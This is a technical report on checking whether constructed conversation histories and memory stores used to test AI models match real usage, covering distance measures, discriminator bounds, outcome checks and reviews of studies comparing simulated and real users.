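# Checking Constructed Conversation Histories and Memory Stores Against Real AI Use

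## What constructed states are and how they are compared with real ones

A constructed state is a long conversation history, a memory store, or both, that a tester writes or generates so that an AI system can begin a test as if people had already used it for a long time. A memory store is a list of short statements about the user that a product saves in one conversation and supplies again in later ones. The systems tested this way are mostly assistants that run on large language models. An assistant's answers depend on everything the product gives the model, including the conversation so far and, in many products, a memory store.

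Suppose a test calls for an assistant with 200 past turns and 60 memory entries, where a turn is one user message and its reply. Someone who sends five messages a day would need 40 days to build that up, and a tester would need hundreds of such people to estimate how often the assistant behaves a certain way. By the time they finish, the developer may have replaced the model. A language model can write the same amount of text in minutes. Constructing the state also lets the tester control its contents, for example by putting a single outdated address in the memory store, leaving everything else unchanged, and observing what the assistant does with it.

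Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, give similar reasons for using simulated users, which are language models that play the human side of a conversation. Expert-written user messages are expensive and do not scale, and some stress tests would be infeasible with human participants. But they also note that a model told only to "act as a user" tends to write long, overly cooperative messages that real users would not write.

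### How a wrong mix gives a wrong rate

Unrealistic states matter because a test result is an average over states. As an invented example, suppose an assistant sends a parcel to the wrong address 11% of the time when its memory store holds an old address, and 1% of the time when the store is clean. The old address is a stale entry, meaning a statement that was true when saved but no longer is. If 30% of real users have an old address on file, the error rate in real use is 0.3 × 11% + 0.7 × 1% = 4%. If only 10% of the constructed stores have one, the measured rate is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. This is half the real rate, and testing more stores of the same kind will not correct it.

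Each store in this example describes a plausible user with a plausible address, but the proportions across the stores are wrong. To detect this kind of fault, the tester has to compare the whole set of constructed states with a reference set, which is a sample of real conversations, sessions or memory entries. The tester can do this in three ways. Feature checks compare measurable properties of the two sets, discriminators test whether members of the two sets can be told apart, and outcome checks compare how the tested system behaves in each set.

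### Feature checks

A feature is any measurable property of a state, such as its number of turns or the share of its memory entries that are stale. A feature check compares the distribution of a feature in the constructed and real sets, because different distributions can have the same average. For example, a set in which half the histories have 20 turns and half have 380 has the same average as a set in which every history has 200.

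For features that sort things into categories, the usual measure is total variation distance. Write P(x) for the share of category x in the real set and Q(x) for its share in the constructed set. Then

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

Suppose user turns in the real histories are 60% new requests, 30% follow-ups and 10% corrections, while those in the constructed histories are 50%, 48% and 2%. The differences are 10, 18 and 8 percentage points, and half their sum is 18, so the distance is 0.18. Making the two distributions equal would require relabeling 18% of the constructed turns. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no categories in common.

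Total variation distance works badly for quantities because it ignores how far apart two values are. If three real conversations have 1, 3 and 8 turns and three constructed ones have 4, 6 and 8, the distance is 2/3, because only the value 8 occurs in both. It is still 2/3 if the constructed conversations have 40, 60 and 8 turns. Wasserstein distance takes the size of the gaps into account. For two samples of equal size, it is the average gap between values paired in sorted order. In the first case, the pairs are 1 and 4, 3 and 6, and 8 and 8, so the gaps are 3, 3 and 0 and the distance is 2 turns. In the second case, the distance is 32 turns.

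Wasserstein distance and total variation both measure how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein distance weights each piece by how far it moves, whereas total variation, as *Mimic and Classify* (2018) notes, counts any move as one unit. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) accordingly compares simulated chat users with real ones using total variation for labels such as intent and emotion, and Wasserstein distance for conversation length and error counts. Wasserstein distance is in the units of the feature, so a distance of 2 turns cannot be meaningfully added to a distance of 2 errors.

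Two samples from the same source will also differ a little, so a two-sample test checks whether the observed gap is larger than chance would produce. A simple version pools the two samples, divides the pool into two groups at random many times, and counts how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the original ones. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the divisions, the tester concludes that the sources differ. The six conversations above are few enough to check every division. There are 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three, and 12 of these give a Wasserstein distance of 2 or more, so a gap of 2 turns between samples this small is not evidence that the sources differ. In very large samples, even differences far too small to matter will pass the 5% threshold, so the results should include the distance as well as the verdict.

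A simulator can also match real users on one feature and still differ from them on others. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compares several simulators with human conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The human conversations averaged 4.31 turns, while the simulators' averages ranged from 3.55 to 8.62. One prompted simulator averaged 8.62 turns without a length constraint and 4.45 with one, which is close to the human average. But its longest turn in a conversation averaged 160 words, compared with 252 in the human data. Checking more features helps, but checking each one separately can miss errors in how they combine. For example, a constructed set can have the right shares of long histories and stale entries but put the stale entries in the wrong histories. A long list of features also doesn't guarantee a high explained share, which is the fraction of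 the variation in a behaviour's probability that the features account for.

### Discriminators

A discriminator is a person, a classifier or a language model whose task is to tell constructed examples from real ones. Nobody has to choose the features in advance, and a good discriminator can use combinations of features that no one thought to measure. Its accuracy is also exactly related to total variation distance.

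Mix equal numbers of real and constructed states and draw one. If a state x has probability P(x) in real use and Q(x) among constructed states, the best possible rule answers "real" when P(x) is larger and "constructed" when Q(x) is. That rule is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half their difference, and P and Q each sum to 1, so the sum comes to 1 + TV. Hence

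best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

In the parcel example, suppose a discriminator is given only whether the store holds an old address. The best rule calls a store with an old address real and a store without one constructed. It correctly classifies 30% of the real stores and 90% of the constructed ones, which averages to 60%. The total variation distance between 30/70 and 10/90 is 0.2, and (1 + 0.2)/2 gives the same accuracy, 0.6.

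In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) state the same result as an error rate, with the best possible classifier erring at a rate of ½ − TV/2. They note that no trained classifier can do better, so TV is at least 2 × accuracy − 1 for any observed accuracy. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) gives a step-by-step proof. An accuracy of 80%, for example, implies a distance of at least 0.6.

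That figure treats the 80% as exact, but a measured accuracy has sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) subtracts an allowance for this error. If the 80% comes from 50 real and 50 constructed test states, the lower bound at 95% confidence drops to about 0.47; with 500 of each, it is about 0.56. The test states must not have been used to train the classifier. Accuracy also varies between training runs, so *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), a study from another field with the same statistical problem, trains the classifier several times and reports the spread.

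For current simulated users, the lower bound on the distance from real ones is high. *MIMESIS* (2026) measures how far a judge's accuracy at separating human from simulated conversations is from the 50% expected from guessing. The gap is 42.3 percentage points when Claude Opus 5 plays the user, 46.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 48.7 for GPT-5.5. If the judge saw equal numbers of both kinds, the distances between human and simulated conversations are at least 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97 respectively. These bounds hold whether the accuracy is above or below 50%, because the verdicts of a judge that is nearly always wrong can be reversed. The same three models scored 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5 for similarity of writing style, compared with 2.3 to 3.3 for smaller simulators, but were about as easy to detect as the smaller ones.

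A classifier that fails to tell constructed states from real ones proves much less than one that succeeds. An accuracy of 52% means only that the distance is at least 0.04. Tao and colleagues show that this lower bound falls below the true distance by twice the gap between the classifier's error and the lowest possible error, so a classifier 20 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one understates the distance by 0.4. Such shortfalls are easy to imagine with long states. For example, a classifier that reads only the latest message cannot detect that memory entry 12 contradicts entry 47.

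The choice of judge model also affects the result. Hathidara and colleagues used GPT-4o as the simulated user throughout and changed only the judge. Average scores for similarity to the human original, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, and GPT-4o itself gave the highest. They also showed judges a real and a simulated conversation side by side and asked which user sounded more human. This report calls the share of pairs in which the judge picks the constructed conversation the realism win rate. The simulated user came out clearly ahead when GPT-5 or GPT-4o was the judge, but level or behind when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 was. A result from a single judge model is therefore hard to interpret, and a pass from a judge in the same model family as the simulator is the weakest evidence.

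Even with an exact total variation distance, a tester could not work out the error in the measured rate, which matters most, from the distance alone. If the assistant behaves the same way in a given state whoever wrote it, the error is at most the distance times the range of the behaviour's probability across states. In the parcel example that limit is 0.2 × (11% − 1%), or 2 percentage points, which was the actual error. But the error can also be smaller than the limit. With a distance of 0.6 and an unknown range, it could be anything from zero to 60 points. For example, if constructed users differ from real ones only in how often they write "please", and politeness doesn't affect the behaviour being measured, a discriminator could reliably tell them apart and the measured rate would still be right.

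### Outcome checks

In an outcome check, the tester runs the system from constructed states and compares how often the behaviour occurs with how often it occurs in real use. This doesn't require a list of features or a judge of realism.

What it does need is a great many examples, because the behaviours that testers worry about are often rare. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists, and 80% is a common target. For two rates p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of examples per group is roughly

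n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This comes to about 1,140 examples per group for 4% against 2%, the rates in the parcel example, and about 5,300 for 4% against 3%. A tester with 200 examples per group would detect the difference between 4% and 2% only about one time in five, and would most likely report that the rates do not differ significantly, which would be true but almost uninformative. A confidence interval for the difference is less misleading because it shows how large a difference is still consistent with the data.

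The examples also have to be independent. A thousand turns from five long histories are much closer to five examples than to a thousand. Collecting 200 turns from each of 1,140 real users, at five messages a day, takes about 45,000 days of use in total. Anyone with the logs of a working product already has this much data, but an outside tester does not and often has to rely on feature checks and discriminators instead.

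*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) makes all three comparisons, using a simulated user that types requests into a conversational search system. In the feature comparison, the simulator averaged 37.5 words per message with its default prompt, against 12.8 for real users. The discriminator comparison used AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random simulated example a higher "simulated" score than a random real one. Chance is 0.5, and AUC was at least 0.85 with every prompt tested. The outcome comparison used nDCG, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a search system puts relevant passages at the top. On turns where real users' requests found little, nDCG was 0.136 too high with the prompted simulator.

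Telling the simulator to be terse fixed message length, but the classifier could still separate the two groups and most of the error remained, with the overstatement falling only to 0.087. Retraining the model's weights on real messages brought the AUC to 0.45, which meant the classifier could no longer separate the groups, and reduced the error to 0.014, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The classifier was therefore a better guide to the error than message length was. However, this was one study of single search requests with 82 test turns, and long histories leave far more room for differences that a classifier would miss.

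The choice of outcome also matters. The simulator's relevance judgments ranked competing search systems in much the same order as human assessors' judgments did, even after the researchers removed the simulated user's persona. A user model that gives the wrong absolute level may therefore still be adequate for testing which of two systems is better.

A match checked on one system may not hold on another. *ConvApparel* (2026) tests for this by changing the assistant. It pairs simulators built from conversations with a good shopping assistant with a bad one, and checks whether they change as real shoppers do. The simulators built from human data did, becoming more frustrated, asking more clarifying questions and accepting fewer recommendations. The problem is greater for constructed histories, because half of every history consists of an assistant's replies, and a newer model would have replied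 differently.

### The reference set is a choice

The reference set a tester picks to represent real use can decide the result of the comparison. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 8 turns per conversation in its own collection, against 2 in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the two large public collections. Constructed conversations with a median of 8 turns would match the *ThoughtTrace* collection but look four times too long compared with the other two.

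Papers differ in what they count as a turn, so a feature check that compares a published average with its own count can be off by a factor of two. Jin and colleagues count every message as a turn, so their 8 means four exchanges and the 2 means one prompt and one reply. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) count a user message and its reply as one turn in *WildChat*, and report an average of 2.54. The human average of 4.31 in *Controllable User Simulation* also comes from WildChat data.

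WildChat is a collection of conversations with free chatbots that Zhao and colleagues hosted on the website Hugging Face, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first full release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users needed no account but agreed to have their conversations published, which presumably deterred many people with something private to discuss. About 41% of the conversations go beyond one exchange, and 3.7% beyond ten. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged over 10% of user turns in the original collection, so the public version lacks much of the material that a safety tester would look for first.

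Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered an older dataset, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, between April and August 2023. It contains a million conversations with 25 models from a website where people could try out and compare chatbots. Nearly half are with one model, Vicuna-13B, which is not typical of current assistants. The researchers warn that most users were hobbyists and researchers testing the latest models, and that the data contain many repeated prompts, including some that scripts may have submitted in batches.

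ThoughtTrace has longer conversations and newer models, but a more artificial setting. Its 1,058 participants came through Prolific, a service that recruits people for paid studies. They did two tasks they chose themselves, with ten minutes for each, and wrote down their thoughts as they went. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reporting their thoughts can change how people behave. The ten-minute limit also rules out anything that develops over days.

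None of the three collections contains memory entries, so they offer no comparison for the 60 entries in the running example, and they offer little for the 200 turns. One could try to join a user's separate conversations into a long history, but WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled form of their internet address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) filtered out addresses that several people probably shared, which left 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, an average of about 1.4 each.

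Real samples also differ from one another, so the distance between constructed and real states is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two real samples. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and in simulated conversations. They then grouped all the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often each cluster occurred, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence between real users and other real users with similar goals was 0.028. For the 24 simulators it ranged from 0.246 to 0.608, so even the closest simulator's divergence was nearly nine times as large. For writing tasks, the divergence was 0.020 between real users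 and 0.411 to 0.660 for the simulators.

Most of that 0.028 is probably noise. By the usual large-sample approximation, two samples of 5,000 from the same distribution over 500 clusters would differ by about 0.025 by chance. This kind of baseline therefore gives the smallest distance that even a perfect set of constructed states could be expected to reach, and a tester who required a distance of zero would reject real conversations.

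A comparison with WildChat alone does not show how much the result depends on the choice of source. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people who used the service on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%, respectively. In their purposes, WildChat users were closer to the most active Copilot users (a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.26) than to the least active (0.34). These divergences are based on nine broad categories, so they can't be compared with the figures of Mehri and colleagues. A large part of the later WildChat data also consists of prompts with identical templates, which look more like automated traffic than conversation. Constructed states that matched WildChat perfectly would share all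 these features, so they would misrepresent a product whose users resemble Copilot's as much as WildChat does.

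## Simulated chat users compared with real ones on eight features: the realsim study

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Yu Lu Liu and colleagues present realsim, which compares features of simulated chat users with those of real ones. They started with about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. GPT-4o-mini summarised the user's goal in each conversation in under 20 words, for example to create a resume for an accounts assistant position. Language models then played users with the same goals, so the real and simulated conversations are at least about the same tasks.

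The reference set is a narrow selection from the two collections. The researchers kept only English conversations, used only the non-toxic part of WildChat, and hand-picked conversations in which a user spent at least four turns on a single task. If the user later changed the subject, the researchers cut everything after the change. The resulting set covers 16 domains, including cybersecurity, mental health, songwriting and job applications, with 50 to 95 conversations in each. It excludes most real use, since most WildChat conversations end after one exchange. It also excludes all changes of topic. Its conversations average 7.01 user turns, nearly three times the WildChat average.

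Seven simulated users worked through the scenarios. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 each played two, one with a generic persona ("a human user") and one with an informed persona that a language model wrote to suit the scenario, such as an adult newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. According to the prompts for these three models, people make typos, find typing an effort and tend to give information bit by bit. The seventh simulated user was UserLM, a model trained on WildChat to write user messages. GPT-4o-mini was the assistant in every conversation.

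The researchers then compared the two sets of conversations on eight features.

| Feature | What the researchers measured | How they compared it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | User turns, and total words in the user's messages | Wasserstein distance |
| Language errors | Errors that a rule-based grammar checker finds | Wasserstein distance |
| Intent | The purpose of each turn, such as finding a fact or generating text | Total variation distance |
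| Feedback | Whether a turn praises, criticises, or asks for a redo, a continuation or a clarification | Total variation distance |
| Emotion | One of six emotions, or neutral, for each sentence | Total variation distance |
| Identity | Personal details the user discloses, such as age, illnesses, relationships and plans | Total variation distance |
| Knowledge | Statements about what the user does and doesn't seem to know | Similarity in meaning |
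| Linguistic style | Reading level and variety of vocabulary | Side by side, with no distance |

A GPT-5 model labelled intent, feedback, identity and knowledge. The researchers checked its labels by hand on 90 conversations and found 21 mistakes in 540 identity labels. Its accuracy on explicit negative feedback is less certain, because it applied that label only 15 times in the check.

### Equal averages, different conversations

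Length and language errors are the simplest of the eight features, and they show that averages can be misleading. In the table below, the first three numeric columns give the paper's averages per conversation, and the last three give Wasserstein distances from the real users.

| User | Turns | Words | Errors | Distance: turns | Distance: words | Distance: errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
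| Real users | 7.01 | 150 | 9.17 | | | |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 10.77 | 1.52 | 60.4 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.01 | 418 | 2.06 | 0.91 | 267.8 | 7.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 6.34 | 524 | 2.95 | 0.70 | 373.3 | 6.22 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.03 | 659 | 9.91 | 1.98 | 509.6 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 7.01 | 2,102 | 6.52 | 1.23 | 1,951.3 | 3.05 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.32 | 309 | 2.00 | 2.69 | 208.8 | 7.33 |
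| Gemma 3, informed | 5.23 | 412 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 287.5 | 7.33 |

Real users wrote 150 words per conversation and GPT-5.2 with an informed persona wrote 2,102, both over 7.01 turns. That is about 21 words per turn for real users and 300 for GPT-5.2. A tester who checked only the number of turns would have reported a perfect match. At these rates, the user's side of a 200-turn history would be about 60,000 words instead of 4,300, so the assistant would start the test with far more text to read.

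Even the matching average number of turns is weak evidence that the simulators behave like real users, because they could not end a conversation before turn 4 and the researchers stopped every simulation after turn 10. A simulator that picked its last turn at random from that range would average 7. Conversation lengths can also be distributed differently when the averages match. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona has the same average as real users, but its distribution is 1.23 turns away from theirs. GPT-4o-mini with an informed persona averages 6.34 turns, yet its distribution is closer, at 0.70 turns away.

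The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the gap between the two averages, because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel in the distance. Comparing the two numbers therefore shows whether the mismatch runs in one direction. For the number of words written by GPT-5.2 with an informed persona, both are about 1,950, so when the simulated and real conversations are each sorted by length, the simulated ones are longer at practically every rank. For Gemma 3 with a generic persona, the averages differ by 159 words but the distance is 209, so some of its conversations must be shorter than the real ones at the same rank, even though its average is higher.

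For language errors, the best simulator depends on whether simulators are ranked by average or by distance. GPT-5.2 with a generic persona has the average closest to that of real users (9.91 against 9.17), but its distance is 4.02, more than five times the gap between the averages. UserLM (1.87) and GPT-5.2 with an informed persona (3.05) both have smaller distances.

The near match between GPT-5.2's error figure (9.91) and real users' (9.17) also depends on the unit, because GPT-5.2 with a generic persona wrote 659 words per conversation, over four times as many as real users. The paper calls the figure a rate in one place and a number of errors in another. If it is the number per conversation, GPT-5.2 made 1.5 errors per 100 words and real users made 6.1. If it is a rate per word, GPT-5.2's conversations contain over four times as many errors as real ones. The two measures can't both match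 when the lengths differ this much, and errors per word is probably the one to match if the test is about whether the assistant can understand garbled messages.

UserLM's word count is low partly because the researchers, on its developers' advice, rejected any message shorter than 3 or longer than 25 words and generated another. Real users sometimes paste in a document, which this limit prevented UserLM from doing. In one real conversation, the user supplied a patient's full case details, including vital signs and examination findings, and asked for a diagnosis. UserLM received only the short summary of that task and wrote about a 13-year-old having a panic attack.

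### Feedback, disclosure and emotion

Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users. The total variation distance between simulated and real feedback was about 0.45 for both versions of GPT-4o-mini and between 0.25 and 0.28 for GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, compared with 0.07 for UserLM. The prompted simulators also disclosed more about themselves, often mentioning relationships, past events and plans, and expressed more emotion, usually joy. Their requests differed too. Real users applying for jobs mostly asked the assistant to write or edit a resume, whereas GPT-4o-mini tended to ask how to improve one.

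Informed personas made disclosure less realistic. They raised the distance on identity from 0.58 to 0.92 for GPT-5.2, from 0.50 to 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.58 to 0.89 for Gemma 3, but barely changed the distances on intent and feedback. A model given a biography in its prompt probably works it into the conversation, while a real person with diabetes who wants a cover letter has no reason to mention the diabetes. GPT-5.2 with an informed persona was the closest of all seven simulators to real users on emotion, at 0.02, but the furthest from them on both disclosure and word count.

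UserLM was the closest to real users on most features, but it had an advantage because many of the reference conversations come from the collection its developers trained it on. A feature can also match overall and still be wrong in individual domains. UserLM's overall distance on emotion was only 0.03, but it did not reproduce real users' tendency to express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names. The correlation between its emotion rates and the real ones across the 16 domains was 0.47, the lowest of the seven.

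Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier for chatbots to deal with, so tests that rely on them may make chatbots look better than they are. This is plausible, because if users explain their circumstances without being asked, write clearly and like the answers, a test will rarely reveal that an assistant fails to ask for missing information or handles complaints badly. (Complaints and requests for a redo in chat correspond to correction density, which researchers have measured in coding sessions.) But realsim compares only the users' side of the conversation, so it doesn't measure whether the assistant did better with simulated users.

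### Whether assistants score higher with simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did measure this, using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. Normally a language model plays the customer, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, on 165 tasks with three people per task, and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

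The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The transcripts suggest why. One person who wanted to return an air purifier answered the agent's request for identification with just "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences what it did and didn't remember and finished in three turns.

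To score the simulators, the researchers average six numbers between 0 and 100 into a User-Sim Index. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style, the way users give information, the way they seek or offer clarification, and their reactions to errors. Each is an average over several features, and the score for one feature compares the simulator's average M with the human average H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

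For example, 29.0% of people's turns were three words or shorter, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7. For politeness, the rates were 15.3% and 49.0%, and the score is 48. The fifth number, an outcome check, is 1 minus the average gap between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulator, with the gap measured at each of five levels of task difficulty. The sixth measures how closely a model's ratings of the agent agree with people's ratings of the same conversations.

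DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0. Comparing the three groups of participants with one another gave 92.7, so even the best simulator was well below the score expected of a new group of people. But the behaviour scores compare averages, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of turns in realsim.

The index also hides a large difference between behaviour and outcomes for GPT-4o, which scored only 31.5 for communication style but had an average gap in success rates of 0.096. That gap was the smallest of any simulator in the main results and barely larger than the 0.081 between groups of people. GPT-4o's least realistic features therefore seem to have had little effect on whether this agent completed these tasks.

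Making a simulator more realistic on some features, such as politeness, can make the outcomes worse. In a small experiment on 50 of the tasks, the researchers used a single persona prompt, based on their own findings, to instruct GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, and push back when the agent made mistakes. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, and the model gave less of its information at the start. But the share of turns expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The average gap in success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

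The agent succeeded less often with the four simulators trained specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty following complicated role-play instructions rather than to greater realism. One of the four, UserLM, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. Its index was only 62.0, although it did best on most features in realsim. It may suit open-ended chat much better than tasks in which the customer has an order number and a precise goal.

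The human results also have limits. The participants lived in the United States and were acting out someone else's problem, so they had less reason to get angry or give up than a customer with a cancelled flight. The researchers also had GPT-5 judge how well people played their roles and kept only the conversations that passed. When tested, GPT-5 rejected 6 of 40 conversations that humans had judged acceptable. If it tended to reject careless or unhelpful participants, the remaining ones were more cooperative than real customers, and the true gap could be larger. The automatic check on the agent is also rough, because participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that it marked as failures to be successful.

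### Changing the assistant

All of these comparisons hold the assistant fixed, but testers usually want simulated users to try out an assistant that real users haven't used yet. Suppose real shoppers accept a recommendation in 60% of conversations with a good assistant and 40% with a bad one. A simulated shopper that accepts 60% of the time whatever the assistant does will match real shoppers' acceptance rate in data from the good assistant, and collecting more of that data won't expose the problem. But a test using this simulated shopper would rate the two assistants equal.

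*ConvApparel* uses a test called counterfactual validation to check whether simulated users' behaviour depends on the assistant in the right way. The test takes simulators built from conversations with a good shopping assistant and pairs them with a bad one. Matching averages shows only how users behave in one situation, so a simulator that merely repeats typical messages can pass a check on averages but should fail counterfactual validation.

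The Google researchers collected 4,146 shopping conversations from 897 paid participants. They routed about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad assistant without telling the participants. They prompted it to misread keywords slightly, dwell on the least important requirement and insert fun facts, and they also made its product search worse. Participants then reviewed each conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. The rate of reported frustration was 0.06 with the good assistant and 0.16 with the bad one, and the rate of reported satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23 respectively.

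*ConvApparel* tested three kinds of simulator, all using Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, one also saw the three most similar real conversations at each turn, and one was a model fine-tuned on the real conversations. According to Google's account of the paper, the simulator with only a prompt stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad assistant, unlike the other two.

The paper measures the remaining differences with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, a value of 0.2 for words means that at some word count, the shares of real and simulated users at or below it differ by 20 percentage points. With the bad assistant, the statistic for accepting recommendations was 0.201 for the prompted simulator and 0.015 for the fine-tuned one. Two groups of 300 real conversations with the good assistant differed by 0.095,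 so the fine-tuned simulator was as close to real users as another group of real users could be expected to be. It was much further off on the number of turns, at 0.436, compared with 0.872 for the prompted simulator and 0.033 between the two groups of real conversations.

Two problems weaken these results. The fall in acceptance among real shoppers was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much acceptance should have changed in the simulations. The researchers also had a language model estimate frustration from the transcripts, and its estimates correlated only weakly with what shoppers said they had felt (0.17, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement in ranking). Human readers did no better, at 0.12. The test can therefore establish only that simulated shoppers sound frustrated at the right times, which is enough if the assistant sees nothing but their words.

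With the bad assistant, the simulator fine-tuned only on conversations with the good one was closer to real shoppers on turns, words and acceptance than the version in the main comparison, which was not restricted in this way. This result in the paper's statistics is odd, because more relevant training data should have helped. The difference may be due to chance in training, in which case small differences between simulators in this study mean little. The bad assistant was also an extreme case. Simulated shoppers that react properly to its irrelevant fun facts may not respond to the small differences between two versions of a working product.

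The simulators adapted to the new assistant but were still easy to detect. A discriminator trained on real and simulated conversations was 99% accurate, and a much simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%. A language model that was given a detailed list of signs to look for, but not trained for the task, was only 57% accurate, so a tester who relied on it would have concluded that the simulated conversations were almost indistinguishable from real ones.

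A discriminator's results also depend on its training data. When the researchers trained one to separate real shoppers from the prompted simulator, it identified only 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as simulated. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations separated them from real ones perfectly. A discriminator trained on an earlier set of constructed states can therefore pass a new set only because the new set has different faults.

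### Using synthetic conversations in place of real ones

Another way to test whether constructed conversations are realistic enough is to use them in place of real ones. *Why Synthetic Isn't Real Yet* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2025), later published as *Mirage* (2026), did this with phone calls to contact centres. The task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a call, such as whether the agent had verified the customer's name. An automatic procedure searched for the prompt that made a language model best at this task, using either real or synthetic transcripts as examples.

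On real test calls, the prompts from real transcripts scored 0.664 on average across four models, and those from the best synthetic method scored 0.598. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and weights yes and no answers equally. The gap was larger for the other languages in the study than for English.

The researchers also compared the transcripts on 17 features. The best synthetic method adds features such as hesitations at rates taken from real calls, but its transcripts did not match those rates. Interactional disfluencies, one of the kinds of hesitation measured, occurred in 15–30% of real turns but only 1–6% of synthetic turns across all methods. Synthetic turns were also positive in tone 15–25% of the time, compared with 5–6% in real calls. Devanathan and colleagues did not test which of these differences caused the lower score, so correcting the hesitations and tone might or might not close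 the gap.

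## Topic drift and changing speakers in conversations that last weeks: REALTALK and LoCoMo

Most simulated conversations in the studies above would take minutes. A constructed history may represent weeks of use, and over weeks people change the subject, return to earlier topics and get to know each other. Few public datasets cover the same people for that long. LoCoMo is a widely used constructed dataset that does, and REALTALK is a set of real conversations that researchers collected to compare with it.

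LoCoMo (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains ten conversations, each between two language-model agents. Each agent has a persona and a timeline of life events, which the two discuss in dated sessions, sometimes sharing images. Human annotators then corrected inconsistencies, so LoCoMo cannot be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) reports that each conversation has 19 to 32 sessions and 369 to 689 turns. One conversation has 30 sessions between January and September 2023, or about one every eight days.

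Several of the same researchers then collected the real conversations for *REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025). They recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25, most of them students, and had each exchange messages with two of the others. Eight of the ten conversations lasted 21 days and two lasted 16. Participants had to send each partner at least 50 messages a day, chat as if with a friend, mention dates and places, and share images from the web, but they could make things up.

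| Average per conversation | LoCoMo | REALTALK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 27.2 | 21.9 |
| Turns | 588 | 894 |
| Tokens (word fragments) | 13,377 | 17,110 |

REALTALK's length is weak evidence of how much people write by choice, because the study set a daily minimum for messages and a target of 16,000 words per conversation. Participants sent 2.31 messages in a row on average. If each run counts as one turn, each person sent about 52 messages a day to each partner, barely more than the rules required.

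The table uses Lee and colleagues' figures for LoCoMo's length, but *Goal-Directed Search* gives 17,390 tokens for the same ten conversations, which would make them slightly longer than REALTALK's. Token counts, like turn counts, can therefore be compared only if the tester counts both sets in the same way.

### Emotional expression and persona stability

Lee and colleagues scored every speaker on 11 measures. For emotion diversity, a classifier assigned each message one of 11 emotions. If p(x) is the share of a speaker's messages with emotion x, the diversity is

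H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

This is 0 for someone who always expresses the same emotion and 3.46 for someone who expresses all 11 equally often. Emotion stability is the share of a speaker's messages that express the same emotion as that speaker's previous message. GPT-4o-mini scored each message's empathy out of 6, with up to two points each for warmth, understanding the other person's experience, and asking about it.

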